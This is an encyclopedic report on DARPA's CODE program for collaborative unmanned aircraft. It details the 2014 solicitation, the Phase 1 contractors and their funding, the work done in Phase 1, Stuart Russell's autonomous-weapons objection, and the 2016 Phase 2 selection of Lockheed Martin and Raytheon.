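# The Phase 1 contractors of DARPA's CODE program and the selection of Lockheed Martin and Raytheon

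## The CODE program and the terms of its competition

Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) was a US military research program to write software that lets several existing unmanned aircraft work as a team under one human commander. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the program. DARPA is the part of the Department of Defense that pays companies and universities to develop new technology. Its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2016 President's Budget Request* gives the agency's mission as keeping the United States technologically ahead of potential adversaries by finding and supporting breakthroughs. CODE belonged to DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, which invested in platforms, weapons and integrated systems (DARPA, 2014).

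DARPA opened the competition for CODE in April 2014 and planned the work in three phases. Several companies, including Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Leidos, won Phase 1 contracts. In June 2016 DARPA moved on to Phase 2 with Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, which it announced in *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016). The program has since ended.

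### The problem

In the mid-2010s, most unmanned aircraft in service required constant control by a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, supported by a large number of analysts, according to DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015). Flying more aircraft therefore required more crews. All of these people worked through a radio link to the aircraft, so an enemy who jammed the link could cut the aircraft off from its crew.

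DARPA's notice to industry, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), describes the weaknesses in more detail. Existing aircraft could do very little by themselves when a situation changed. They also worked in isolation. An aircraft near the enemy got no help from others close by and depended on distant assets for navigation, communication and information about targets outside its own view. Large crews were expensive and slow to react. In DARPA's judgment, protecting the existing fleet better by traditional means would be expensive or impossible.

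The "denied environment" in the program's name is an area where an enemy jams or disrupts communications and satellite navigation, or threatens the aircraft themselves. DARPA (2019) reported that in a February 2019 test over the Arizona desert, six small unmanned aircraft carrying CODE software completed their mission objectives with communications offline and GPS unavailable.

DARPA's proposed remedy was collaborative autonomy, software that lets several unmanned aircraft share data, divide tasks and coordinate their actions with little human direction. For example, an aircraft with a long-range sensor could locate a mobile missile launcher and guide a cheaper aircraft toward it until the launcher was within range of the cheaper aircraft's own short-range sensor. DARPA listed this kind of help among the services aircraft could provide each other, along with relaying messages, helping an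 aircraft that has trouble navigating, and overwhelming an enemy's defenses with numbers.

The example also shows why DARPA expected to save money. If one aircraft can use another's sensor, nobody has to build a single aircraft that carries everything. DARPA added that losing such an all-purpose aircraft could be catastrophic for a mission, whereas a commander with a mixed team could choose aircraft to suit the task. The team could also include cruise missiles and decoys, which DARPA counted as unmanned aircraft for the purposes of CODE.

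In the plan DARPA described in January 2015, the aircraft would continuously assess their own condition and surroundings and recommend actions for the team. A human supervisor would approve a recommendation, reject it, or direct the team to collect more data. One person would control six or more aircraft. DARPA's program page, *CODE*, gives no number and describes one commander directing all the aircraft that a mission requires. In both descriptions, the aircraft find targets and engage them "as appropriate under established rules of engagement", which leaves unclear how much a supervisor would have to approve during an attack.

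DARPA described CODE as an outgrowth of one of its earlier programs, Manned-Unmanned Collaborative Autonomy, in its March 2014 budget request, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014). The new program was to concentrate on aircraft that the armed forces already owned and make them less dependent on satellites for navigation and communication.

### The solicitation of April 2014

DARPA briefed industry before it asked for proposals. In *U.S. military researchers ready to kick off program to enable unmanned aircraft* (2014), the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics announced that the meeting would be held on 11 April 2014 in Arlington, Virginia. The morning overview was unclassified, though export-control rules limited it to US citizens and permanent residents. The afternoon sessions, on the specific capabilities DARPA wanted, required a secret clearance. DARPA had room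 for 150 people, at most two from each organization, and let companies present their own research so they could find partners.

The formal solicitation, DARPA-BAA-14-33, followed on Friday, 25 April. BAA stands for "broad agency announcement", in which an agency describes a research problem and invites bidders to propose solutions. A search turned up no copy of the solicitation. The fullest dated account of its terms is Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014), published on 29 April. Bidders had until 2 May, one week after the release, to submit an abstract and until 10 June to submit a full proposal. The short first deadline gave companies that had attended the briefing an advantage over those that first learned of the program from the solicitation.

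DARPA asked for work in four areas:

- **Autonomy of the single aircraft.** Software was to manage an aircraft's subsystems, equipment and flight path, both in routine conditions and when something went wrong.
- **The commander's interface.** A mission commander needed displays and controls with which to follow several aircraft at once, change their objectives during a mission and give them instructions where necessary.
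- **Autonomy of the team.** The aircraft were to build and maintain a common picture of their surroundings, and to form joint plans that used the strengths of each.
- **An open architecture.** This is a software design with published interfaces, so that parts from different companies fit together. It also had to work over poor or jammed communications.

The areas depend on each other. If an aircraft cannot handle its own faults and flight path, its commander has to attend to it as a pilot would and cannot supervise five others. The common picture has to come from the data the aircraft can exchange, which may be very little in a denied environment. DARPA returned to this problem in its January 2015 notice and asked for a technical justification of what the aircraft should send each other, and when, at different levels of collaboration.

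Phase 1 had two tracks. System integrators were to design the whole CODE system and combine its parts. Technology developers were each to build one supporting technology, such as an interface or a planning method. DARPA called the integrators' track "Track A" and gave it the broader goals of showing that collaborative autonomy was valuable in a tactical setting, getting it to the forces quickly, and creating a framework to which others could add new missions and aircraft.

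The integrators also controlled much of the access to the later phases. In January 2015, with Phase 1 under way, DARPA invited companies, universities and laboratories without CODE contracts to present their technologies to the Track A teams. Each presenter would get ten minutes, plus five for questions, and no payment. An integrator could build an idea it liked into the system it was to demonstrate in Phases 2 and 3. A technology could therefore still enter CODE after the June 2014 deadline, but by this route its developer had to convince an integrator. DARPA advised that ideas already tested in a relevant setting stood the best chance.

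The table gives the plan for the three phases as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported it, with one date corrected.

| Phase | Work | Planned dates | Planned funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System analysis, architecture, design and critical technologies | Late 2014 to early 2016 | $14.3 million |
| 2 | Detailed design and demonstrations in flight | Early 2016 (printed as "early 2017") to mid-2017 | $15 million |
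| 3 | Full mission capability, shown in three series of flight tests | Mid-2017 to end of 2018 | $25 million |

The printed start date for Phase 2 is almost certainly an error, because it would leave a gap of a year after Phase 1 and then only a few months for a detailed design and a flight program. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015), published in February 2015, also suggests an error, since it places the first flight demonstrations in fiscal year 2016 (October 2015 to September 2016). This was already a delay, as DARPA had planned those flights for fiscal year 2015 in its March 2014 budget request.

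### What the known terms leave open

The press accounts and DARPA's later notices do not include the criteria DARPA used to judge proposals, the number of awards it expected to make on each track, or any rule for moving from Phase 1 to Phase 2. The solicitation very probably contained some criteria, since the same office's call for Robotics Challenge proposals two years earlier had sections for award information and evaluation criteria (DARPA, 2012). But those criteria were for a robotics contest and do not show what DARPA wanted from CODE bidders.

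The missing rule matters most for the 2016 decision. If the solicitation specified that only two integrators would continue, DARPA chose Lockheed Martin and Raytheon under a plan that every competitor knew from the start. If it left the number open, DARPA decided on two later, perhaps because of the Phase 1 results or the available funding. The reported budget is only weak evidence. Each phase had funds for "contractors" in the plural, so DARPA does not seem to have planned on a single winner. The nearly equal sums for Phases 1 and 2 fit a smaller field with larger contracts about as well as an unchanged one.

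### Budgets, awards and obligations

The planned funds for the three phases add up to $54.3 million, which ExecutiveGov, a news site on government business, rounded to a "potential value of $54 million". The value was only potential because a Phase 1 contract gave a company no claim to the $40 million set aside for the later phases.

The figure also did not cap what DARPA could spend on CODE. In March 2014 DARPA had budgeted $8 million for the program in fiscal year 2014 and $15 million in 2015. Eleven months later it raised the 2015 figure to $25 million and requested $27 million for 2016. The total for those three years is about $60 million, more than the solicitation foresaw for contractors in all three phases through 2018. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the program's budget also has to cover costs outside its contracts with industry. Still, the increase shows that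 the plan of April 2014 was an early estimate, so $14.3 million may not be what DARPA actually paid for Phase 1.

Only the contracts show what individual companies received, and DARPA often does not sign these itself. In those cases, DARPA chooses the research and supplies the money, while a contracting officer at another government office, called the contracting agent, signs and administers the contract on DARPA's behalf. For most CODE contracts, the agent was the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

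AFRL's November 2014 notice, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2014), is typical. It records a $4,215,460 contract with Leidos, which the laboratory's office at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio signed on 25 November. The program's name is at the top, but DARPA's name appears nowhere, so a search for CODE awards under DARPA will miss this one. For the meetings of early 2015, however, DARPA listed its own Contracts Management Office as the responsible office.

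In the contract's number, FA865015C7514, the first six characters identify the Air Force office and the "15" after them stands for the fiscal year. Fiscal year 2015 began on 1 October 2014, so a contract signed that November carries a 15. This may be one reason some accounts place the CODE awards in 2015.

The $4,215,460 is an award value, the full sum stated when the parties sign a contract. An obligation is the sum that the government legally commits to the contract in a given fiscal year. The two often differ because an agency can commit the money for a long contract in installments. For example, a hypothetical $4 million contract might show an obligation of $1.5 million in its first year and $2.5 million in its second. Later changes to a contract can also raise its obligations above the value first announced. A one-year obligation well below the award value therefore does not necessarily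 mean that the contract was cut, and two companies can be compared fairly only on the same measure and over the same years.

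## The companies that won Phase 1 contracts

Ten companies won Phase 1 contracts for CODE. Lockheed Martin, Leidos and Raytheon had the largest, and the other seven had much smaller ones. DARPA's June 2016 announcement names only eight. The missing two, Leidos and Barnstorm Research, appear in a table of DARPA's fiscal year 2015 contracts that Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon administrative office, released under the Freedom of Information Act. The table lists each contract's number, company, contracting agent and program, and the sum the government obligated.

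Sixteen entries in the table are for CODE, and they total $13,826,092. Eleven of them are for the ten companies, because Lockheed Martin has two. The other five are for two other companies, two university institutions and a support contractor, which probably had different roles from the ten.

Award values are harder to find. A search found award notices for only two of the ten companies, Leidos (the AFRL notice) and Daniel H. Wagner Associates. The Wagner notice survives as *Distributed Enhanced for Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2014) on SAM Daily, a website that reprints federal contract notices. Lockheed Martin's Phase 1 amount comes from a June 2016 Pentagon notice, reprinted as ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $6.5 Million and Above* (2016).

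| Company | Probable track | Award date | Award value | Fiscal 2015 obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | System integrator | No notice found | $4,346,896 (government share) | $3,946,896 |
| Leidos | System integrator (inferred) | 25 November 2014 | $4,215,460 | $2,887,391 |
| Raytheon | System integrator | No notice found | Unknown | $2,032,589 |
| Scientific Systems Company | Technology developer | No notice found | Unknown | $599,538 |
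| Barnstorm Research | Technology developer (inferred) | No notice found | Unknown | $547,436 |
| Soar Technology | Technology developer | No notice found | Unknown | $534,887 |
| Smart Information Flow Technologies | Technology developer | No notice found | Unknown | $520,978 |
| TT Government Solutions | Technology developer | No notice found | Unknown | $298,083 |
| Daniel H. Wagner Associates | Technology developer | 21 November 2014 | $328,392 | $263,392 |
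| SRI International | Technology developer | No notice found | Unknown | $209,762 |

Lockheed Martin's obligation is the sum of two entries under the same agreement number, $3,826,896 and $120,000. The smaller entry is labeled "6.2", the Pentagon's budget code for applied research.

Lockheed Martin's agreement also took an unusual form. DARPA signed it directly as an "other transaction", a type of prototype agreement exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. According to ClearanceJobs, Lockheed Martin had to contribute $2,173,448 of its own, which brought the value of its Phase 1 work to $6,520,344. The company's share was exactly one third, the minimum the law then generally required when only established defense contractors took part in such a project.

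### When the companies won

AFRL administered the other nine contracts, which are numbered consecutively from FA865015C7506 (Wagner Associates) to FA865015C7514 (Leidos). It awarded the Wagner contract on Friday, 21 November 2014, and the Leidos contract on Tuesday, 25 November. The seven contracts numbered between them, including Raytheon's, probably date from the same few days, although an office can reserve a block of numbers and sign the contracts out of order.

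The only clue to the date of Lockheed Martin's agreement is its number, HR0011-15-9-0002, which places it in fiscal year 2015, beginning in October 2014. The agreement was probably in force by January 2015, when DARPA described Phase 1 as under way. Accounts that date the awards to 2015 may have relied on the press release about DARPA's meetings for outside companies (DARPA, 2015). That release came two months after AFRL signed with Wagner Associates and Leidos.

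The year in the spending table is probably the budget year the money came from, not the year in which an office committed it. The table for 2015 includes several contracts whose numbers date them to fiscal 2016, such as one with the Estonian company Cybernetica. Agencies can spend research money for two years, and a single contract can draw on two budgets. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes one such contract in *DARPA Tackles DDos Attacks with Contract Award*. DARPA committed $725,155 from the 2015 budget and $1,429,743 from the 2016 budget when it signed the contract.

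Some of the $8 million budgeted for CODE in fiscal 2014 may also have funded the November 2014 contracts. If so, the companies had received more by the end of fiscal 2015 than the table shows.

### How DARPA divided the money

Lockheed Martin, Leidos and Raytheon together received $8,866,876, or 64% of CODE's fiscal 2015 obligations. The seven technology developers shared $2,974,076, or 22%. The remaining 14% went to the five other recipients.

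Raytheon had the smallest of the three large contracts, but its obligation was still 3.4 times that of Scientific Systems Company, the developer with the largest obligation, and almost ten times that of SRI International. This difference fits the two tracks, since a company designing the whole system needed a larger team than one building a single part.

The three large sums do not show how DARPA ranked the companies. The 2015 obligation covers 91% of the government's Phase 1 funding for Lockheed Martin, 80% of Wagner Associates' award and 68% of Leidos's, the three contracts for which both figures exist. If Raytheon's percentage fell within that range, its award was between $2.2 million and $3.0 million. Three contracts are few to base an estimate on, but they suggest that Raytheon had the smallest of the three large awards as well as the smallest obligation.

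Based on the same figures, the Phase 1 contracts were worth roughly $14 million to $16 million in total. The ten companies' obligations come to $11.8 million, and the known balances on the Lockheed Martin, Leidos and Wagner contracts raise this to $13.6 million. The balances on the other seven contracts would add between $0.5 million and $2.2 million at the same percentages. DARPA had planned $14.3 million for Phase 1, so it seems to have kept fairly close to the plan if it paid the contracts in full.

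### Was Leidos a system integrator?

It is reasonably clear that Lockheed Martin and Raytheon were both integrators in Phase 1. Lockheed Martin defined the system's requirements and prepared a preliminary design of the whole prototype, which was integrators' work. The evidence for Raytheon is indirect: when DARPA announced Phase 2, it wrote that both companies had "augmented their respective teams" with technology developers from Phase 1, which implies that Raytheon already led a team.

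No source found identifies the track of Leidos, a large defense and technology contractor in Reston, Virginia. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to tackle second phase of DARPA CODE project* (2016) comes closest. It describes the two tracks and names Leidos as a Phase 1 participant alongside Lockheed Martin, but does not connect Leidos to either track. It also does not mention Raytheon or any of the developers as Phase 1 participants, so the names it includes are weak evidence of who the integrators were.

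The funding amounts are the best evidence. Leidos's award was only 3% below the government's funding for Lockheed Martin's Phase 1 work. Wagner Associates, the only technology developer with a known award value, received less than a tenth as much. In 2015, the government also obligated more money to Leidos than to Raytheon, and nearly seven times the average for the developers.

The titles of the two surviving notices also suggest that Leidos worked on the whole system and Wagner on one particular technology. AFRL's notice for Leidos has only the program's name as its title, while Wagner's title begins with "Distributed Enhanced", apparently the start of a technology's name. This is weak evidence, because contracting offices do not choose such titles consistently.

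In June 2016, however, DARPA's program manager, Jean-Charles Ledé, after describing Phase 1, mentioned behaviors that DARPA had selected "between the two teams". This could mean that CODE had only two integrators from the start, but the phrase is just as natural if a third had already left, because Ledé was speaking at the announcement of the Phase 2 contracts, when only two teams remained.

On balance, Leidos was probably the third system integrator. Its absence from DARPA's list of six technology developers does not prove this, because the list covers only developers that would work with the Phase 2 integrators. The list also omits Barnstorm Research, whose small contract makes it an unlikely integrator. If Leidos was an integrator, DARPA reduced the number of integrators from three to two in 2016.

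### TT Government Solutions and Vencore Labs

One name in the spending table, TT Government Solutions, does not appear in DARPA's later list of Phase 1 developers, which instead has "Vencore Labs dba [doing business as] Applied Communication Sciences", of Basking Ridge, New Jersey.

Vencore and TT Government Solutions are almost certainly the same firm. The other five companies on DARPA's list appear in the table under their own names, so only four of the nine consecutive AFRL contracts could be Vencore's: those of Raytheon, Leidos, Barnstorm and TT Government Solutions. Raytheon and Leidos are plainly different companies. Of the other two, TT Government Solutions is a much better fit for a communications firm, because it also had contracts in DARPA's 100 Gb/s RF Backbone program, on high-speed radio links, and its Advanced RF Mapping program, on the use of the radio spectrum.

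The trading name Applied Communication Sciences was in use before Phase 1 ended. SAM Daily's *EdgeCT (ACS)* (2015), a notice of a June 2015 DARPA award, abbreviates the name in its title and lists a contact at Applied Communication Sciences. AFCEA confirms that Vencore Labs traded under this name in Basking Ridge. A document with both legal names would settle the question, but none was found.

### What the technology developers worked on

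For most of the technology developers, the available sources do not reveal what the contract required.

Scientific Systems Company, of Woburn, Massachusetts, is the best documented of the Phase 1 contractors. *SSCI is developing algorithms for swarming UAVs to counter anti-access/area denial environments*, from International Defence, Security, & Technology, appears on the company's website and names it as one of six companies assisting CODE. The title refers to software that coordinates large groups of unmanned aircraft in areas an enemy tries to keep US forces out of.

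*Active Collaborative Automatic Target Recognition (ACA)* (2020), a company report published by DARPA, describes software that lets several aircraft search for and identify targets together, using cameras, infrared sensors and radio receivers. To save bandwidth, the aircraft send their operator only short, high-priority clips. Scientific Systems demonstrated the software with up to 30 live and virtual aircraft, and it ran in real time on equipment that fits on a small unmanned aircraft.

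This closely matches what CODE needed, because an aircraft with a jammed or weak radio link cannot send continuous video. Scientific Systems also tested the software in live trials run by Raytheon and the government, under a separate $650,000 Raytheon subcontract. However, the report credits DARPA's small-business research program, under a topic on locating radio transmitters from very small aircraft, and does not mention CODE. The company may have adapted this software for CODE, or its CODE contract may have paid for something related.

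There are only hints about what the other developers did in CODE. TT Government Solutions' radio work suggests that it dealt with communications among the aircraft. Smart Information Flow Technologies, of Minneapolis, also had a contract in Communicating with Computers, a DARPA program on how people and machines exchange information. That experience would have suited work on the commander's interface, but the company also worked in other fields. SRI International's DARPA contracts ranged from navigation to the destruction of chemical weapons, so they don't indicate its role in CODE. The search produced nothing specific on Barnstorm Research or Soar Technology.

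### Other recipients of CODE money

The five remaining entries in the Washington Headquarters Services table do not look like awards from the main Phase 1 competition.

| Recipient | Fiscal 2015 obligation | Type of contract |
|---|---|---|
| Schafer Corporation | $784,058 | Order under an older Navy contract |
| KeyW Corporation | $488,347 | Order under a 2014 AFRL contract |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | $276,735 | Order under a 2012 DARPA contract |
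| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | $236,000 | Share of a contract covering many programs |
| Ziva Corporation | $200,000 | Separate AFRL contract |

Most of this comes from the contract numbers. Schafer, KeyW and the Applied Physics Laboratory received orders under umbrella contracts, which let an agency buy work as needed without a new competition each time. Schafer had similar orders in more than a dozen other DARPA programs, on subjects as different as cancer biology and computer security, so it was probably helping DARPA's staff manage CODE. It received $784,058, more than any technology developer received that year.

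MIT's contract number also appears in the table under programs on radar, radio communications and computer security. This suggests that the contract was for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the university's defense research center, although the table names only the university. In CODE's final demonstration in February 2019, DARPA combined the Applied Physics Laboratory's work with Raytheon's software. The laboratory's role in 2015 is unclear.

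Ziva is the most likely of the five to have joined CODE as a developer. It had its own AFRL contract, but the number, FA865015C7567, is 53 places after Leidos's, so AFRL probably signed it later in the fiscal year. No source found describes what Ziva or KeyW did for the program.

### The claim about Boeing

Nothing in these records shows that Boeing took part in Phase 1. The spending table lists Boeing under several other DARPA programs, including a $59.4 million entry for a project to launch satellites from an aircraft, but not under CODE. It lists Argon ST, a Boeing subsidiary, under two other programs but also not under CODE. The nine AFRL contracts are consecutive, with no gap where a tenth contract, with Boeing, could be missing.

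Boeing could still have worked on CODE as a subcontractor, because the table lists only companies that the government paid directly. It could also have held a contract funded entirely from another year's budget, though none of the ten known winners did. A brief search found no published source showing that Boeing did either.

The claim may come from a mix-up with System of Systems Integration Technology and Experimentation (SoSITE), a DARPA program to spread a combat aircraft's tasks across several manned and unmanned aircraft. SAM Daily's *Sys of Sys Integration Tech & Experimentation (SoSite)* (2014) records an $8,632,927 contract award to Boeing on 30 September 2014. The AFRL office that signed that contract also signed the CODE contracts with Wagner Associates and Leidos eight weeks later. The two programs' similar subjects and contract dates make a mix-up plausible, but nothing found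 proves it.

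## What the contractors produced in Phase 1

In Phase 1 the contractors produced requirements, preliminary designs, software and simulations. No report was found of a CODE aircraft flying in this phase, which fits DARPA's plan to begin flights in Phase 2. The earliest reported flights found are the Phase 2 tests at Naval Air Weapons Station China Lake, California, which DARPA described in January 2018.

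### Designs and simulations

DARPA's February 2016 budget request, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2016), gives the fullest list of the work. The list covers fiscal year 2015, which included most of Phase 1. DARPA put the program's funding for that year at $19 million.

The work included trade studies, which compare the advantages and disadvantages of different designs, and dividing selected missions into smaller tasks. An attack on a mobile missile launcher, for example, might consist of searching an area, identifying the launcher, following it and sending an aircraft to strike it. This helps designers see which tasks require cooperation and what data the aircraft have to exchange.

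The program also developed algorithms for collaboration, tactics, methods of communication and an interface for the supervisor. DARPA's list does not credit any of this to particular companies. Lockheed Martin defined requirements and prepared a preliminary design of the whole prototype. Raytheon, as the other continuing integrator, presumably did similar work, but no description of its design was found.

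DARPA evaluated the algorithms, tactics, communications and interfaces in "high fidelity faster-than-real time simulation". Such a simulation can run a two-hour mission in much less than two hours, so researchers can repeat the mission many times with more jamming, fewer aircraft or different enemy defenses. They cannot learn from the simulation whether the software would run fast enough on an aircraft's own computer, or how real radios would perform.

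DARPA left much of that for fiscal year 2016. It planned to put a first release of flightworthy software on a mission computer and to fit the test aircraft with a radio for a mesh network, in which each aircraft can pass on messages from the others. The first flights were to check basic functions, formation flight, navigation without GPS and the processing of sensor data on board. DARPA planned to test the collaboration at the center of the program, including the software's methods for combining sensor data and sharing out tasks, in real-time simulation rather than on those flights.

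### DARPA's claim of success

In DARPA's June 2016 announcement of Phase 2, Ledé called Phase 1 a success. He said the program had demonstrated "in simulation, the potential value of collaborative autonomy", but gave no figures.

DARPA had evaluated the software against "key performance objectives", but its budget request does not include the scores, the objectives or any statement that the software met them. A useful result would compare a collaborating team with the same aircraft working separately. It might give the number of targets found and aircraft lost in each case, and the amount of jamming.

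A search for papers by the contractors with measured results from Phase 1 found none. The closest document, the Scientific Systems report on target recognition published by DARPA, does not mention CODE. It presents improved accuracy as the software's main innovation but gives no accuracy figure. It does report that Raytheon provided up to $3.5 million to put the technology on its Coyote unmanned aircraft under another DARPA program, and that Scientific Systems sold three licenses for related software for $100,000. These deals suggest that customers found the technology useful, but they do not show how well anything performed in CODE's simulations.

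Export controls may partly explain why figures from the simulations are missing. These rules restrict technical information about unmanned aircraft, so DARPA admitted only US persons representing US organizations to its March 2015 meeting on the CODE architecture. The missing figures are therefore not evidence that the simulations went badly, but without them outsiders can't check DARPA's account of the result.

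Ledé said that DARPA had worked with the contractors to draft "transition plans for possible future operational systems", or plans for moving the software into equipment that the armed forces would use. No such plan appears to be public either. In February 2016 DARPA listed the Air Force, Army and Navy only as "potential" partners, so the drafts were probably not based on a firm commitment from any of them. By March 2019, DARPA said CODE was set to transition to the Navy.

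### The autonomous behaviors

Ledé also announced that DARPA had selected "about 20 autonomous behaviors" between the Lockheed Martin and Raytheon teams. A behavior is something an aircraft or a group of aircraft can do by itself once given an objective, such as searching an area together.

No list of the 20 turned up. The best guide is a set of eight "current leading capabilities" in the February 2016 budget request. DARPA does not say these are among the 20, but the two documents are close in date, so a large overlap is likely.

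| Capability | What the aircraft would do |
|---|---|
| Collaborative navigation without GPS | Help each other work out their positions |
| Formation flight | Keep set positions relative to each other |
| Simultaneous arrival | Reach a moving target at the same time from several directions |
| Reassignment of targets | Redistribute targets by priority after losing aircraft |
| Synchronized search | Coordinate a search with different types of sensor |
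| Collaborative communication | Pass messages through each other, or use other techniques to stay in contact |
| Closed-loop tracking and identification | Keep following and identifying a target, using new data to adjust |
| Terse communication | Combine data and divide tasks with very short messages |

Even one entry, such as simultaneous arrival, can involve a lot of coordination. Suppose two aircraft fly at 100 kilometers an hour, one 20 kilometers from a stationary target and the other 30. The nearer would arrive after 12 minutes and the farther after 18, so the nearer one has to slow down or take a longer route. If the target moves, both times change and the aircraft have to adjust again. They also need to agree on where the target is, possibly over a radio link that an enemy is jamming.

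An aircraft that has identified a vehicle can send the vehicle's type and coordinates in a terse message, which takes far less data than a picture. The other aircraft then have to rely on that identification, since they cannot check the picture. Looking at the target with several sensors can reduce the risk of a mistake. In its January 2015 notice, DARPA gave better identification as a reason for combining different sensors and viewing angles.

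DARPA had apparently selected the eight capabilities before deciding exactly how the software would provide them, so they were not necessarily finished. In February 2016 it still planned to choose the algorithms during fiscal year 2017, which began that October. The June announcement fits this reading, because DARPA planned to implement only "an initial subset" of the behaviors in Phase 2.

Ledé's phrase "between the two teams" also leaves unclear whether each team had its own behaviors or both worked from a single list. The plan to implement a subset in each of two software architectures suggests a shared list, but DARPA did not say that the two subsets would be the same.

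### The commander's interface

DARPA described the human-system interface in more detail than any other part of Phase 1. The interface was meant to show the commander both the existing plan and alternatives to it. In its June 2016 announcement, DARPA gave the example of a commander who takes some aircraft off their current tasks to search a new area.

DARPA's example has no particular setting. To make it concrete, suppose that six aircraft are each watching one section of a coast, and the commander wants three of them to search an island:

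1. The commander circles the three aircraft on the display and says, "This is Group 1."
2. The commander circles the island on the map and says, "Group 1 search this area."
3. The software makes the three aircraft a sub-team and divides the island among them.
4. It gives their three sections of coast to the aircraft that remain.
5. It displays the new plan and any effect on the mission's other objectives. Here, each remaining aircraft would have twice as much coast to watch.
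6. Depending on rules set before the mission, the software either carries out the plan immediately or waits for the commander to approve it.

The commander draws two circles and speaks two short sentences. Without the software, someone would have to plan a search route for each of the three aircraft and then decide what to do about the coast. The fourth step is especially useful because the commander never mentioned the coast, and a commander supervising many aircraft could easily forget what three of them had been doing.

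That step is also the best reason for the software to wait for approval. The commander ordered a search of the island but did not order a thinner watch on the coast, and might withdraw the order after seeing its effect. But waiting takes time and requires the commander's attention for every change, so acting immediately makes sense for minor or urgent changes. DARPA did not explain who would set the rules or which actions would need approval.

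In the June 2016 account, the software could act on a new plan without separate approval. This is a looser arrangement than the one DARPA described in January 2015, in which the supervisor ruled on the aircraft's recommendations. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, since the earlier one concerns the aircraft's own recommendations and the later one concerns a plan that follows from the commander's order.

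DARPA released a video of the interface and called the research "promising" and "early". It also claimed that the grouping function "significantly simplifies" the control of large groups. DARPA's announcement includes no measurements from operator tests that could support this claim, such as how many aircraft one person handled, how long new orders took or how many mistakes people made. It clearly shows how the interface was meant to work but gives little evidence of how well one person could use it under pressure.

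### The two open architectures

The contractors were developing the interface and the autonomy software in two open architectures, each based on standards that particular services already used. The DARPA announcement gives them as follows:

- **Army and Navy:** Future Airborne Capability Environment (FACE) and Unmanned Control Segment (UCS).
- **Air Force:** Open Mission Systems (OMS) and Common Mission Command and Control (CMCC).

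Each pair covers both the aircraft and the systems that control it. FACE is a standard for software on board aircraft, and UCS for the systems that control unmanned aircraft. OMS defines how an aircraft's mission software connects to equipment such as sensors, while CMCC, as its name indicates, concerns command and control. CODE needed both kinds because its software had to run on the aircraft and communicate with a commander's station.

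DARPA did not explain why it used two architectures, but the division between the services is the likely reason. CODE was supposed to be an affordable addition to existing aircraft, and DARPA hoped to interest all three services. Software built only to the Air Force's standards would have needed more work before the Army or Navy could use it, and vice versa.

DARPA seems to have originally planned one architecture rather than two. In January 2015 it wrote about defining "a common framework" that would make it easier to add other companies' modules and reuse the program's results elsewhere. Its working group was then considering FACE and OMS together, along with military communications standards such as Link 16, a radio network for exchanging tactical data. The February 2016 budget request still refers to a single "standard based open architecture". DARPA may have found that one framework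 could not satisfy all the services, or it may have used "architecture" loosely in the earlier documents.

The choice meant that a developer who wanted a search algorithm to run in both architectures would have to connect it to two sets of interfaces and test it twice. If the algorithm itself stayed the same, this would still be much less work than rewriting it for each service.

Neither DARPA's announcement nor any other source found links either company to a particular architecture, so it is unclear whether the two teams each took one of the two architectures.

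### The objection about autonomous weapons

In May 2015, during Phase 1, the computer scientist Stuart Russell criticized CODE in his part of *Robotics*, a comment by four researchers in the journal *Nature*. He presented the program as a sign of planned uses for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. He was concerned that CODE aircraft would carry out entire strikes where jamming prevented contact with a commander.

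No direct reply from DARPA turned up, but DARPA said in its January 2015 announcement that one human would supervise the aircraft, which would engage targets under established rules of engagement.

The interface's two modes only partly support this answer. The commander can stop a plan before the aircraft act if the rules require approval and the radio link works. If an enemy jams the link, the aircraft must hold back or act on rules set earlier. DARPA's example involves a search, so it does not show which mode would apply to an attack.

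Later tests strengthen Russell's case. In November 2018 DARPA reported trials in which aircraft received objectives from a human commander, then found and engaged targets in mock strikes with communications denied, including "pop-up" targets that were not in the original plan. A commander without a working link could not have approved an attack on a target that appeared after contact was lost. Human supervision in that case would consist of the objectives and rules set beforehand, which is much weaker than a decision about each target.

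## The selection of Lockheed Martin and Raytheon in June 2016

On 3 June 2016, DARPA announced that it had "recently awarded" Phase 2 system integration contracts to Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. Six technology developers from Phase 1 were to work with them. Both contracts went to divisions that build missiles: Lockheed Martin Missiles and Fire Control in Orlando, Florida, and Raytheon Missile Systems in Tucson, Arizona. This fits the program's scope, since DARPA counted cruise missiles as unmanned aircraft in CODE.

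In Phase 2, DARPA planned to move beyond simulation by testing some of the Phase 1 behaviors on one or two real aircraft, accompanied by several virtual ones. In such a test, the software on a real aircraft exchanges messages with simulated aircraft as though they were flying nearby, so engineers can test a team of eight, for example, while flying only two. This is cheaper and safer than flying all eight, but engineers learn less about the radio links because most of the team is not in the air.

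In the announcement, DARPA also said that if the flights succeeded, it "could move to Phase 3, in which one team would test the capabilities" with up to six real aircraft. One person would command the aircraft in a search and attack against "an active, unpredictable adversary". "One team" almost certainly means a contractor's team rather than a team of aircraft, because the team carries out the test. Lockheed Martin and Raytheon were therefore still competing, and by June 2016 at the latest they could expect only one of them to reach Phase 3.

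### Lockheed Martin's $7.4 million

DARPA added Phase 2 to Lockheed Martin's existing Phase 1 agreement in a modification numbered P00005. According to the Pentagon notice that ClearanceJobs reprinted, the modification was worth $7,397,174 in government money. Lockheed Martin again had to pay one third of the cost.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government funding | $4,346,896 | $7,397,174 | $11,744,070 |
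| Lockheed Martin's share | $2,173,448 | $3,698,587 | $5,872,035 |
| Total | $6,520,344 | $11,095,761 | $17,616,105 |

The notice does not state the Phase 2 total of $11,095,761, but it follows from the other figures.

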